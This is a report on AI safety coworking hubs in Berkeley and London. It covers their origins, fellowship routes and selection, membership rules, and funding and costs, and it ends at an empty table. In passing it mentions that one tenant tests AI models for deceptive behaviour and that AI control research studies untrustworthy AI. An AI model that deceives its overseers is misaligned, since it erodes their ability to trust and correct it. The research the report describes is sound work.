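# Shared Offices for AI Safety Fellows in Berkeley and London: Funding, Governance, Social Effects and Links to Effective Altruism

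## What the hubs are and how they came about

Constellation, in Berkeley, California, and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) are shared offices for people who work on AI safety. Each houses small research organisations, independent researchers and groups of trainees, and provides them with food. Four such offices opened between 2021 and 2023, three in Berkeley and one in London. One of the Berkeley offices has since closed.

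AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. The term can cover ordinary problems, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, but the people in these offices are mostly concerned with catastrophes. Constellation says it works on the risks of humans permanently losing control of civilisation to AIs, mass death or human extinction, and authoritarian regimes becoming entrenched on a large scale. The daily work ranges from studying how AI models work internally to writing policy memos.

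Much of the field's early money and many of its early people came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. EA took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers and students in Oxford, and its first causes included charities that fight disease in poor countries. Many of its members later concluded that preventing human extinction would do even more good, and came to see AI as a likely cause of extinction. Some call themselves longtermists, meaning they give great moral weight to people who will live in the far future.

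The rationalist community is a network centred in Berkeley around LessWrong, a website where people have discussed clear reasoning and the dangers of AI since 2009. Many people belong to both this community and EA, while others who work on AI safety belong to neither. A researcher can be linked to EA by receiving money from its donors, having friends and colleagues in the movement, sharing its beliefs, or identifying as an effective altruist. Researchers can easily have EA funding without calling themselves effective altruists.

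A fellowship in AI safety is a funded, fixed-term programme of research or training, usually lasting one to six months. Its participants are called fellows, and those who start together form a cohort. Most fellows work under a mentor, a senior researcher or strategist who supervises their project. A hub is a shared office that hosts fellowship cohorts, individual researchers and several AI safety organisations. Organisations whose staff work there long term are called member organisations. A newcomer on a three-month fellowship may therefore eat lunch with the head of a research institute.

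### Berkeley, 2021 to 2023

Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, opened the Lightcone Offices in August 2021. Lightcone described them as a space for people working on "x-risk/EA/rationalist things". X-risk is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Three organisations had their main office there: FAR AI, an AI safety research nonprofit; AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop; and Encultured, a start-up. Cohorts of fellows from SERI MATS, now called MATS and one of the larger AI safety fellowships, also used the offices for about two and a half months at a time.

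Lightcone's leaders estimated that 500 to 600 people used the offices in total. They started with keycard records and added guests, party-goers and people from the weeks for which they had shown no data. The estimate counts someone who came for one evening the same as someone who had a desk for a year, so it doesn't show how many people worked there on a typical day. The offices closed on 24 March 2023, after Lightcone's leaders had come to doubt that the community they housed was good for the world. They had earlier planned to move the office to the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel. That site was renamed Lighthaven and became a venue for events and for programmes such as MATS.

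By then Berkeley had a second hub. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on technical AI safety, had set up Constellation, but the exact date is uncertain. The earliest known record is an undated hiring notice, probably from late 2021, in which Redwood Research described Constellation as an office it had created so that longtermist organisations could share knowledge and collaborate. It was hiring an operations manager, a "member experience manager" and a sous chef. The regular users came from two research groups, the Alignment Research Center and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of these hubs.

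In spring 2022, Redwood Research was hiring again and announced that both it and Constellation were expanding. The office was in downtown Berkeley, "thirteen seconds" from a regional rail station. A year later, Constellation had a much wider group of users. Open Philanthropy's grant notice *Constellation — Coworking Space* (2023) reported that professionals from roughly 20 organisations used the space, still including some of Open Philanthropy's own staff.

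FAR AI needed new office space when Lightcone closed in March 2023, and that month it opened its own hub, FAR Labs, in downtown Berkeley. The timing suggests that FAR Labs began partly as a replacement, although FAR AI described it more broadly as an investment in good working conditions for the whole field. About six months after opening, FAR Labs had around 30 members, most of them from four anchor organisations, and FAR AI invited applications with a target of 40 to 50. These figures count only members, a much stricter measure than Lightcone's count of everyone who had visited. FAR AI was still investing in the space in October 2025, when it advertised for a *Co-working Space Manager* to help "a growing community adapt to changing needs".

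### The case for London

LISA opened in September 2023. Its first occupants included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour; Leap Labs, a small company that studies how models work internally; and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Several training programmes also ran there from early on. MATS held its extension, a further research period for fellows who had finished the main programme, and ARENA taught the engineering skills needed for safety research. Individual researchers with posts at Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial College London, Anthropic and elsewhere also worked there.

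Fox, Brozowski and the rest of LISA's founding team explained why they chose London in the post that introduced the hub and appealed for members and donors. They wrote that London was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI labs had offices, naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They added that the city had many researchers and software engineers who wanted to work on AI safety but could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners, family or culture.

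The government was another reason to choose London. Britain had just hosted the first AI safety summit and set up an AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), and London's policymakers and researchers were all within 30 minutes of one another. Visitors could reach the city easily from the rest of the UK, Europe and the United States. Fellowship cohorts were already coming regularly, partly because foreign fellows found British immigration rules easier than American ones. But the founders argued that hardly anyone had paid for the kind of shared infrastructure that Berkeley already had.

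Part of their argument would apply in any city. People were finishing MATS or a relevant doctorate and finding few jobs, because neither universities nor existing organisations were creating posts fast enough. Some carried on alone and were less productive as a result. Others tried to start an organisation and spent months on legal paperwork before they could receive a grant. A hub could give such people colleagues and administrative help until they found a job or set up their own group.

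Fox and colleagues also responded to two objections. The first was that if a few researchers produce most of the valuable work, they will presumably get jobs in industry and never need LISA. The founders replied that they would count a resident's move into an industry safety job as a success, and that companies neglected many lines of research that somebody ought to pursue. The second objection was that a government institute made LISA redundant. They replied that the institute focused on evaluating the most advanced models, whereas LISA would house more fundamental research, and that Apollo was already the institute's partner. Both answers are reasonable, but the first implies that LISA expected to lose some of its strongest people, and so would partly be a place for researchers to work until the labs hired them.

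LISA has moved twice. BlueDot staff, tenants for three years, recalled a handful of people in Moorgate, then a more personalised office in Whitechapel, then the present one in Shoreditch. All three areas are on the edge of the City, London's financial district. Before the move to Shoreditch, LISA said it favoured the area because it was near the technology companies' offices at King's Cross and convenient for the stations that serve Cambridge, Oxford and the continent.

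### Constellation and LISA in late 2026

Constellation has separated from Redwood and now belongs to its own nonprofit, the Constellation Institute. It occupies five floors in downtown Berkeley, where it hosts organisations and visitors. It also runs fellowships, a three-month residency for generalists that began in summer 2026, and an incubator that gives new organisations office space and operational support.

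The number of people who use Constellation is hard to establish because nearly all the figures come from job advertisements, which can stay online for months after their numbers are out of date. Constellation's *Site Operations Lead*, online by February 2025, gave a figure of over 100 people a week on four floors. By March 2025 Constellation had issued a new version of the advertisement with the same weekly figure but five floors. A year later the numbers were much higher. Constellation's *Program Coordinator (analysis-focused)*, online in February 2026, gave a figure of over 250 a week, and its *Director of Site Services*, online in March, gave over 200. The March figure is probably lower only because that advertisement was written first.

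These figures count people hosted, without separating members, fellows and others with a regular place. They seem to exclude most short-term visitors, since each advertisement separately mentions hundreds of "other researchers" who come for shorter visits each year.

Constellation's *Facilities Coordinator / Facilities Specialist*, a June 2026 job advert that survives as a copy on a job board, gives a daily attendance figure of 200 to 400 people. If that is right, any week with a 400-person day would have a weekly total of at least 400. Either Constellation grew quickly in the spring, or it had begun to count visitors and event guests, or the advert says "day" by mistake for "week". The safest reading is that regular weekly use at least doubled between early 2025 and early 2026, and that a fellow who arrives now shares the space with several hundred people.

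Constellation says it houses "dozens" of organisations, drawn from nonprofits, universities, companies and government, compared with about 20 in June 2023. The testimonials on its website come from people at Redwood Research, the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and Anthropic. These people have spent time in the building, but their employers are not necessarily member organisations.

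LISA is based at 25 Holywell Row in Shoreditch, according to the Charity Commission's register entry *Contact information SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, which uses the charity's legal name. A LISA strategy document that was online in April 2025 named the same three resident organisations as at the start, Apollo Research, Leap Labs and BlueDot Impact. It also listed five development programmes: MATS, ARENA, LASR, PIBBSS and Pivotal. Pivotal did not appear in the founders' original post.

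That list is now out of date in at least one respect, because BlueDot Impact, one of LISA's first tenants, was leaving by June 2026. In its invitation, *BlueDot Leaving Party*, BlueDot announced that it was opening an office in San Francisco and that most of its staff were moving there to build it. The founders had hoped to offer an alternative to that region. BlueDot gave no reason beyond the new office, so the move is weak evidence about LISA itself, but it suggests that the Bay Area still attracts organisations away from London.

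LISA has signed for 82,000 square feet (about 7,600 square metres) on six floors of a building still under development in King's Cross, according to La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026), apparently a reprint from the property press. The move is due in 2027. Krzysztof Bar, LISA's chief executive, said the hub had outgrown its current space and wanted room for organisations "that do not exist yet". OpenAI took 89,000 square feet nearby earlier in 2026, and Anthropic has leased 158,000 square feet in the same area. LISA's founders wanted to be near the AI labs, which are now expanding, and the move will bring LISA closer to them.

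### What a hub offers beyond a desk

Fox and colleagues gave examples of what an ordinary shared office lacks for AI safety researchers. Researchers may want ten minutes with someone who can criticise a new idea before they spend a week on it, or who can help with a difficult software package. Some conversations about AI risk are also too sensitive to have in front of strangers from unrelated start-ups. When Fox and colleagues wrote, no other office in London admitted only people who worked on AI safety.

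Meals are the most visible benefit the hubs offer. Constellation provides lunch and dinner every weekday and unlimited snacks, and lists them among the benefits for its own staff. Its executive chef manages a kitchen team of about eight. On Constellation's website, Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, says that "every lunch sparks rich discussions about AI's future". The quote is promotional, but the size of the kitchen team suggests that Constellation takes meals seriously. LISA's founders also promised residents lunches and dinners, and LISA offers visiting programmes a weekly breakfast club.

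The hubs also bring in speakers whom a five-person organisation would struggle to attract. Constellation holds a weekly seminar on technical research, governance, security and other topics. It also runs larger events, including a multi-day policy workshop in August 2024 and a day for industry professionals in November 2025. LISA's early speakers included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. In May 2026, LISA's public calendar listed two hackathons and a talk on automating research into AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy.

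Besides office space, LISA's founders offered residents help with immigration and accommodation, which matters a good deal to a fellow who comes from abroad for three months and needs a visa and a room before starting research. They also planned to act as an employer of record, formally employing people whose own organisation could not, and as a fiscal sponsor, receiving and managing grants for groups that had no legal entity yet.

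The hubs also organise introductions. LISA hosted a dinner, *Dine & Align*, so that 30 fellows from two Cambridge programmes, ERA and AIxBiosecurity, could meet others in British AI safety. In all, 61 people came. Constellation claims on its website that some papers "only exist because their authors met at Constellation". It does not name the papers, and people who already work on the same narrow problems in the same city might well have met anyway. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, says on the same website that Constellation gave him access to a network of researchers that he has found very valuable for his career.

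## Who gets a desk: programmes, admission and membership

People can get a desk at a hub by winning a place on a fellowship that includes one, taking a job at a member organisation, or applying to the hub directly. Constellation runs or helps to run the fellowships it hosts, so its staff influence the selection of many newcomers. LISA mostly hosts programmes that recruit their own participants, and it mainly decides which organisations and programmes to admit.

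### Routes into Constellation

People could get a desk at Constellation in seven ways in 2026. Most of the details below come from Constellation and the two companies whose fellows it hosts. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, copied the exact Astra dates from Constellation's notice.

| Route | Who it is for | Length | Latest round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra Fellowship | People who want to move into AI safety, and some founders | 5 months | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 |
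| Visiting Fellowship | People who already work full-time on AI safety | 3 to 6 months | Autumn 2026 |
| Generator Residency | Generalists, such as programme managers and operations staff | 3 months | Summer 2026 |
| Founders Residency | Founders of new safety organisations | 6 months | 11 January to 2 July 2027 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Researchers and engineers with Anthropic mentors | 4 months | January 2027 |
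| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Outside researchers with OpenAI mentors | 5 months | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 |
| General hosting | Teams and individuals whose work fits none of the programmes | Short or long term | No cohorts |

Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* is for people who already have jobs or grants elsewhere. Constellation covers their housing, travel and meals but pays no stipend, and expects them in the office at least three days a week. They keep their own hours and have no compulsory activities. In its 2025 call for applicants, Constellation said the ideal candidate would already have funding, and either a mentor or enough experience to work mostly alone. Fellows can spend at most six months on the programme in any two-year period.

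The Generator Residency had 27 people in its first cohort. Constellation runs it with Kairos, an organisation that trains people for the field. In Kairos and Constellation's *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, residents described projects ranging from a workshop for experienced professionals considering a career change to tools for studying the welfare of AI models. Some worked for Constellation itself. One was chief of staff to the head of its events and visitors team, and another helped with its incubator. When they launched the residency, Kairos and Constellation argued that the field badly lacked managers, operations staff and founders. They said capable junior people were becoming researchers even when research didn't suit them, because research fellowships were the established way in.

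The Founders Residency appears to be a relaunch of the incubator. Constellation will take three to six teams of up to four people each, which requires at most 24 desks. Applicants must have decided what to build and tested the plan with people who know the area. They supply references, and the strongest applicants speak once or twice with the programme lead. Constellation offers teams desks, introductions and a regular adviser, but no money or back-office help. It expects most teams to move out after the residency. Constellation's building now has seven floors, up from five in 2025.

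Member organisations probably join through general hosting, the route Constellation has described in least detail. An earlier version of its programme list offered workspace, for a fee, to people whose "mission-aligned work" did not fit another programme. Constellation now says it hosts "select individuals and teams". It publishes criteria and selection stages for its fellowships, but its public description of hosting includes neither, although a hosted team may keep its desks much longer than any fellow.

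### Company fellowships in the same building

More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025, according to Anthropic. Not all of them worked at Constellation in Berkeley, because fellows could also work in London or remotely. For the cohorts due to start in May and July 2026, Anthropic named Constellation its "official recruiting partner". Constellation managed applications and interviews and ran the Berkeley workspace. Candidates went through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion.

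OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship in April. Fellows can work at Constellation or remotely, and OpenAI expects each to produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper or dataset. They receive credits to use OpenAI's models but have no access to its internal systems. OpenAI gave a Constellation email address for questions about applications, and the fellowship had the same deadline, start date and end date as Astra.

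One research programmes team at Constellation supports fellows from Astra, OpenAI and Anthropic. The programmes also share some mentors. Three of the 11 mentors Astra lists for experimental research work at OpenAI or Anthropic and take part through their employer's fellowship.

Anthropic offered its 2026 fellows in the United States $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, which is twice what an Astra fellow receives. Astra supports some visas, but Anthropic did not sponsor any, so an applicant without permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada could not take up a place at Anthropic.

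### From application to desk on the Astra Fellowship

Astra is Constellation's main fellowship. The current cohort had to apply by 3 May and arrived on 14 September 2026. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, the programme is for people who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, have relevant technical or other expertise, and hope to get a full-time job in AI safety or start an organisation. Constellation says they need no previous experience in AI safety.

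Applicants choose between two streams, and both require more than that general invitation implies. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* covers experimental research on AI models, such as testing what they can do or finding ways to supervise them. Applicants need to be strong Python programmers and know the basics of machine learning and AI safety. Some mentors prefer applicants with advanced knowledge of AI safety.

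Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* is for people who study how governments, companies and the safety field should respond to AI. Constellation expected the strongest applicants to have "deep familiarity with catastrophic risks from AI". It also preferred people with experience of "cause prioritization", a term common in EA for deciding which problems most deserve money and effort.

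In a separate recruitment post, Constellation said that applicants to this stream should already have engaged with AI safety. It planned to select professionals with several years in the field, junior people with less than about a year of full-time work, such as former MATS fellows, and people in the middle of careers in policy, law, national security or similar areas. The mid-career applicants needed meaningful prior exposure to AI safety, for instance through the ERA or Pivotal fellowships. Many applicants therefore qualified by having completed another fellowship.

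Constellation estimated that the strategy stream's application form would take about 30 minutes. It asked applicants to both streams for a CV and at least two references, and encouraged those applying to the empirical stream to name a referee from its own network when possible. This is sensible because selectors can judge praise better when they know the referee's standards, but it also favours applicants who already have contacts in the field.

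Selection then took three or four stages. Applicants to the empirical stream went through an initial screening, a coding test with a reference check, further work tests and an interview. In the strategy stream, the second stage depended on the mentor, who might set a work test or ask for writing samples before an interview. Strategy applicants had to satisfy a particular mentor as well as Constellation's staff. Constellation kept the names of those who were unsuccessful and could use them when planning later programmes on AI strategy.

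*AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) cites a LessWrong guide from May 2026 that put acceptance at around 3 to 10 per cent for the selective full-time programmes, and at about 1.6 per cent of more than 2,000 applications for the Anthropic Fellows Program. These second-hand estimates are uncertain, and the first is a range for several programmes rather than a figure for Astra.

For this round, Constellation listed 11 mentors for empirical research and 34 for strategy and governance. They came from research groups, think tanks, AI companies and Coefficient Giving. At the start of the programme, empirical fellows pair up with mentors, hear project ideas from the mentor's organisation, and choose one with the mentor. Most strategy fellows also work on their mentor's research priorities. A few have no mentor and research their own questions with help from Constellation's staff.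 Constellation considers only people with several years of full-time work in the field for this option, so a newcomer's choice of subject depends heavily on what the mentors want to study.

Fellows then work full-time in Berkeley for five months. Those who live in Britain can work from LISA instead, and Constellation considers remote work in rare cases. Foreign fellows can come on a J-1 exchange visa, or on an F-1 student visa if their university approves the work.

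Every fellow receives $8,400 a month, or roughly $40,000 over the programme. An empirical fellow can also spend up to $15,000 a month on computing. Strategy fellows have $2,000 for travel to workshops and conferences. Fellows have weekly meetings with their mentor and with a research manager on Constellation's staff.

Towards the end of the fellowship, Constellation helps fellows look for full-time work and expects many of them to join organisations that take part in Astra. Fellows who want to start something new can get advice on hiring, fundraising and running an organisation.

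Anyone who looks up these terms may find outdated ones. In June 2026, Constellation's main Astra page still showed the timetable for the previous round, which ran from 5 January to 31 March, with a three-month extension. In November, Larkin still listed January 2026 as Astra's latest cohort, although the autumn fellows had started seven weeks earlier.

### Cohorts at LISA

The programmes at LISA have their own staff, selection procedures and funding. ARENA held its ninth course from 5 October to 6 November 2026. ARENA takes people who can already program in Python and pays for their travel, accommodation and meals.

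LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) will start its next cohort at LISA on 11 January 2027. Participants spend 13 weeks in teams of three or four, and each team writes a research paper under a supervisor. In the first week they assess several projects and state their preferences, and LASR's staff then put them into teams. Each participant receives £15,000 for living expenses, plus food, office space and flights. Another cohort should follow in June.

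LASR also listed Apollo Research, ARENA, Pivotal (which runs a research fellowship), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (a think tank) and Tarbell (which supports journalism about AI) as users of the office. Its advertisement for summer 2026 had still included BlueDot Impact.

It is less clear whether MATS still holds its extension at LISA. In late 2025, LISA's *Membership overview* still gave the MATS extension as an example of a programme that could run from the centre, along with ARENA and the fellowship of PIBBSS, another research programme. LASR's list for winter 2027 included neither MATS nor PIBBSS, but LASR was only giving examples, so their absence proves little. However, MATS now has its own offices, and its new long-term residency requires people to spend at least a third of their time in one, according to Larkin's entry for the residency.

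### LISA's rules for members

According to an older overview from LISA, individuals could join as affiliates, visitors or residents, and organisations could join as a group. By December 2025, LISA offered only visiting and organisation memberships. Visiting members usually work elsewhere and can reserve a desk when they need one. An organisation can reserve fixed or shared desks for its staff, request a private office if one is free, and bring in a seasonal programme.

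The change seems to leave no category for independent researchers who want to work at LISA every day, a group LISA's founders had wanted to help. Some may still get a desk, but only if they belong to a programme or a small organisation.

LISA's founders published criteria for admitting residents and new member organisations. Fox and colleagues wrote that LISA would consider whether applicants shared its mission, were already competent researchers, and were a "cultural fit". To judge competence, LISA would look for a record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference, and consult MATS mentors, doctoral supervisors or employers. It also wanted people who were humble and curious about ideas.

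LISA's own team would assess applications with an advisory board of leaders from its member organisations. The board had five members when the founders wrote. The people deciding could recognise good research, but would also have to share an office with whomever they admitted. LISA also planned to evaluate residents' work regularly, and the researchers it funded itself would report their progress every three months.

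LISA said in reply to a comment on the EA Forum that it drew no rigid line between technical and non-technical work. It expected many applicants to be researchers visiting briefly from the United States or Europe, or British experts who wanted a desk once or twice a week. All these statements date from when LISA still had residents, so they are better evidence of how it began than of how it chooses members now.

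### Where discretion enters

The founders explained how LISA would check competence, but did not define "cultural fit". The phrase could mean that someone respects confidential conversations and lets others concentrate, or that existing members would enjoy having lunch with them. LISA says it wants a diverse community but also an office with a "cohesive, research-focused, and mission-aligned identity", and an unusual applicant may add diversity but make the office less cohesive. Fox and colleagues were aware of the danger of groupthink and promised to support many different lines of research, partly because nobody could know which would succeed.

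LISA also reserves the right to withdraw membership "in its complete discretion" from an organisation, one of that organisation's employees, or a participant in a programme that is still running. Such clauses are common in membership agreements, and this one does not show that LISA removes people often. But it does mean that an outside programme cannot guarantee desks for the fellows it chooses.

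Constellation's interviewers also have to judge whether an applicant shows "agency", which Constellation describes as taking ownership of ambiguous problems and solving them independently. Agency is harder to measure than skill in Python, and a confident applicant may seem to have more of it than an equally capable shy one.

Oliver Habryka, who led Lightcone, wrote in October 2022 that he had felt very strong social pressure to exclude "interesting but socially slightly awkward people" from its Berkeley office. He had given in, which he called "probably a terrible mistake". He also feared that Lightcone and Constellation, together with the money and status around them, had made the inner circles of EA and the Berkeley community more exclusive. He thought he might have strengthened a social hierarchy that had little to do with what he valued by founding the office. Lightcone published his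 account when it announced that the office was closing.

Habryka was criticising his own decisions, which makes his account more credible than a similar complaint from a rejected applicant. But he did not say who had put pressure on him or how many people he had turned away. He was also gloomy about the whole community at the time, and acknowledged that some of his complaints might come from feeling alienated as it became more professional. His account concerns one office and is not evidence that Constellation or LISA has excluded anyone for being awkward, though a vague test of cultural fit would make it easy for a hub to do so without noticing.

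### When an outside programme chooses

LASR's participants get desks at LISA by passing a skills assessment and an interview with LASR. The programme has no fixed experience requirement, and past participants include undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked directly on AI safety. LISA decides whether to host the programme but leaves the choice of participants to LASR, so someone LISA might have rejected as an individual can spend three months there. Every LASR project aims to reduce existential risk, which still limits the range of people who take part.

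A hub that admits people itself can avoid taking too many with the same interests, and its staff know something about each newcomer before they arrive. Ben Pace, one of Habryka's colleagues, wanted Lightcone to have more control over admissions. He thought Lightcone had put too much effort into absorbing the SERI MATS fellows, given the results. He would have preferred to spend about four days with candidates at a workshop, then invest further in a smaller number of the best.

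The drawback is that one organisation's preferences can shape several cohorts. Constellation selects Astra fellows and has also managed recruitment for Anthropic's fellows, although Anthropic sets its own criteria and supplies the mentors. At LISA, by contrast, a candidate rejected by ARENA can apply to LASR or Pivotal, whose staff judge applications separately.

These arrangements also make it harder to tell how a hub changes people. Astra selects applicants who already worry about catastrophic risks from AI, and the strategy stream favours those who have spent time in the field. If its fellows hold similar views when they leave, that may be because of who was admitted rather than anything the hub did. LISA's mixture of cohorts might make a better comparison, although its programmes also look for people who want to work on AI safety.

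Programmes may come to judge applicants less independently. Bryan Sukidi, a Generator resident, has been building a directory called Talent Commons, in which organisations share data about consenting applicants and participants. Programme organisers and hiring managers could then search all the data at once. MATS, Constellation and Kairos were working with Sukidi on an early pilot in summer 2026. The directory could help a strong applicant who narrowly missed one fellowship to find another. But if organisations also share their assessments, one programme's mistaken judgement could hurt an applicant's chances at others.

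## Who pays for the hubs

Fellows do not pay for their desks or lunches. Much of the hubs' money comes from Coefficient Giving, whose known grants to Constellation and LISA total about $26 million. Member organisations also pay fees, and AI companies may pay for the fellowships that Constellation helps them run, but the hubs publish very little about this income.

### Grants to the hubs

Coefficient Giving recommends grants funded mostly by Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The official notices for the grants below call the funder Open Philanthropy, its name at the time. The two Lightcone figures come from Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, which also lists the funder's other grants.

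| Recipient | Amount | Awarded | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | $3,000,000 | June 2023 | Office space in Berkeley |
| Constellation | $3,200,000 | April 2024 | General support |
| Constellation | $16,750,000 (two grants) | June 2024 | Programmes and operating expenses |
| LISA | £640,000 (about $821,000) over two years | Probably November 2023 | Shared office in London |
| LISA | $237,000 | Date uncertain | General support |
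| LISA | £563,600 (about $739,000) | July 2024 | General support |
| LISA | £1,268,000 (about $1,647,000) | March 2025 | General support |
| Lightcone | $4,500,000 | September 2022 | General support |
| Lightcone | $3,000,000 | October 2023, after its offices closed | General support |

Constellation has received about seven times as much as LISA, but the money was not all for its building. The June 2023 grant was for an office, according to Open Philanthropy's notice, *Constellation*. Two grants in 2024, which total $16.75 million and make up 73 per cent of Constellation's funding, had a much wider purpose that included research, workshops on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), residencies and fellowships.

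LISA's £640,000 grant is harder to date, but November 2023 is most likely. Open Philanthropy had published the grant notice by May 2024. Open Philanthropy later gave LISA another £563,600, which Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI* dates to July 2024. Open Philanthropy wrote that this later grant followed support in November 2023, and a funder would normally refer to its most recent grant.

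Open Philanthropy also announced $237,000 for LISA's general support, which may have been a separate grant or an early version of a larger one. Its next notice, *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025), links to the £640,000 and £563,600 grants but not to this one. If the $237,000 was separate, LISA's total rises from about $3.2 million to $3.4 million. The 2025 notice also confirms the March 2025 grant, which was more than twice the size of the previous one.

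Constellation also received money before these grants, while it was still part of Redwood Research. In 2023, anonymous critics of Redwood estimated that about $7 million of its early funding had gone to the office. This was a third of the just over $21 million they counted in total, which included $20 million from Coefficient Giving. They had shown Redwood a draft and asked for corrections, which makes a large error less likely, but the one-third share is still an estimate. Their figure covers grants from 2021 and 2022, so it does not overlap with the table. Together, the table and this estimate suggest that Constellation had received or been promised about $30 million by mid-2024.

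### Other donors

The next recurring funder is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It gave Redwood $1.27 million, and Lightcone named it as one of its main funders. Tallinn also lent Lightcone about $16.5 million to buy the Rose Garden Inn. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, Tallinn and a group of recommenders each estimate how much good extra money would do at each organisation, and the fund derives its recommendations from these estimates. An organisation that has both funders therefore has to persuade two separate groups of people.

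The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, was briefly a third large funder. It gave Lightcone a substantial amount that year and promised Redwood $6.6 million, which Redwood never received. Its collapse left the Berkeley hubs with fewer alternatives to Coefficient Giving.

The hubs have also asked the public for money. Constellation accepts donations through the page *Constellation Institute, Inc*. Fox asked donors on Manifund, a website where projects seek funding, to help keep the London office going and start a research fellowship there (*Research Director at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*).

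### Fees and rent

Constellation earned $1,062,306 from fees in 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*, a summary of its US tax return under its former name. The summary does not list who paid, but much of the money was probably rent from member organisations. If the 20 or so organisations that used the office that June paid all the fees, they paid about $53,000 each on average.

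Coefficient Giving paid for the space its own staff used, at least while Redwood ran the office. Such payments count as earned income in the accounts, like rent from any other tenant, but the hub would lose them if its main funder left.

Grant money can also reach a hub through its tenants. Open Philanthropy gave the Oxford AI Safety Initiative £14,500 to cover access fees for a shared office. Any member organisation that depends on Coefficient Giving's grants also passes on some of that money when it pays rent. Fee income therefore overstates how much of a hub's income is independent of its largest funder.

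LISA's founders said they let a limited number of short-term visitors in free and charged long-term residents according to their circumstances. They encouraged people who could not afford the fee to get in touch anyway. This policy makes the hub more accessible, but somebody else has to cover the cost of the discounts.

Lightcone now favours charging whenever possible. It mostly charges for the use of Lighthaven, its current venue, and says this has made the social dynamics there "a lot less weird and sycophantic" than at the old offices. Paying customers can complain or go elsewhere, so they have less reason to please their host than people given free desks. Lightcone accepts that charging will prevent some beneficial arrangements.

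Payments from AI companies are the hubs' least documented source of income. Anthropic and OpenAI probably pay Constellation to support their fellowships, but there is no known public figure for either company. The fees for 2023 cannot include these payments, because both fellowships began later. Constellation may therefore depend less on philanthropy now than it did in 2023.

### The largest funder's share

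Constellation's return for 2023 is the only one detailed enough for a rough estimate. The shares below are calculated from Cause IQ's figures.

| Income in 2023 | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from Redwood | $4,341,360 | 72.9% |
| Other gifts and grants | $554,295 | 9.3% |
| Fees | $1,062,306 | 17.8% |
| Miscellaneous | $930 | Less than 0.1% |
| Total | $5,958,891 | 100% |

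When Constellation became a separate charity, Redwood transferred grant money reserved for Constellation, along with other assets, to the new charity. The return does not name the original donor, but Coefficient Giving had awarded $3 million for the office that June, while Constellation was still a Redwood project. If the transfer included that whole grant, Coefficient Giving supplied at least 50 per cent of the year's revenue ($3 million divided by $5.96 million). Its share was 73 per cent if it funded the entire transfer, and 82 per cent if it also gave all the other gifts and grants.

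The true figure was probably between half and four-fifths, though it could be lower if Redwood had already spent some of the June grant. The upper part of the range is more likely because Coefficient Giving had supplied nearly all of Redwood's earlier funding. These percentages exclude any rent the funder paid for its own staff.

The year was also unusual because the new charity received money that Redwood had been holding for it. Constellation spent only $2.8 million of its $6 million in revenue. Its fees could have covered 38 per cent of that spending without any grants, about twice their share of revenue, provided that its tenants could still afford their rent.

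The 2024 figures do not allow a similar estimate. Lucido Data's *Constellation Research Center Inc* gives revenue of $12.6 million, while Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc* gives $13.1 million for the same charity without explaining the difference. Coefficient Giving's grants that year totalled $19.95 million, or 158 per cent of the lower figure. Constellation probably did not record all of this as revenue in 2024, perhaps because some of it was for later years.

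Constellation's balance sheet is consistent with this explanation. Its assets grew from $4.5 million at the end of 2023 to $18.3 million at the end of 2024. That increase of $13.8 million is more than either figure for the year's revenue, so its liabilities must have grown too. They may have included grant money that Constellation had received but not yet counted as revenue. A long lease on a larger building could also have increased both assets and liabilities.

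LISA's accounts do not allow an estimate for any year. Endole's *Safe Ai London Ltd*, a summary of its company accounts to 30 June 2024, gives no turnover. LISA became a registered charity only in January 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. Open Charities' *Safe Ai London Ltd*, a 2026 copy of the register entry, still gave no income figure.

LISA's 2024 accounts suggest it had little cash to spare. It had five employees and £303,000 in net assets, but only about £26,000 in the bank. The rest of its assets may have included grant money it was still owed, deposits or equipment. Coefficient Giving awarded it another £563,600 the following month.

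### What it cost to run the Lightcone Offices

Lightcone has given the clearest account of what a hub costs. Each month it spent $70,000 on rent, about $35,000 on food and drink, and about $5,000 on contractors. Its leaders estimated that staff time cost another $75,000 a year. The total was about $1.4 million a year.

The cost per person depends on how many people used the offices regularly. Lightcone graphed its weekly keycard visitors for 2022 but gave no average. It later wrote that roughly 100 or more people had more or less permanent access. The table uses 100, so the real cost per person may have been somewhat lower.

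| Item | Cost per year | Cost per regular user |
|---|---|---|
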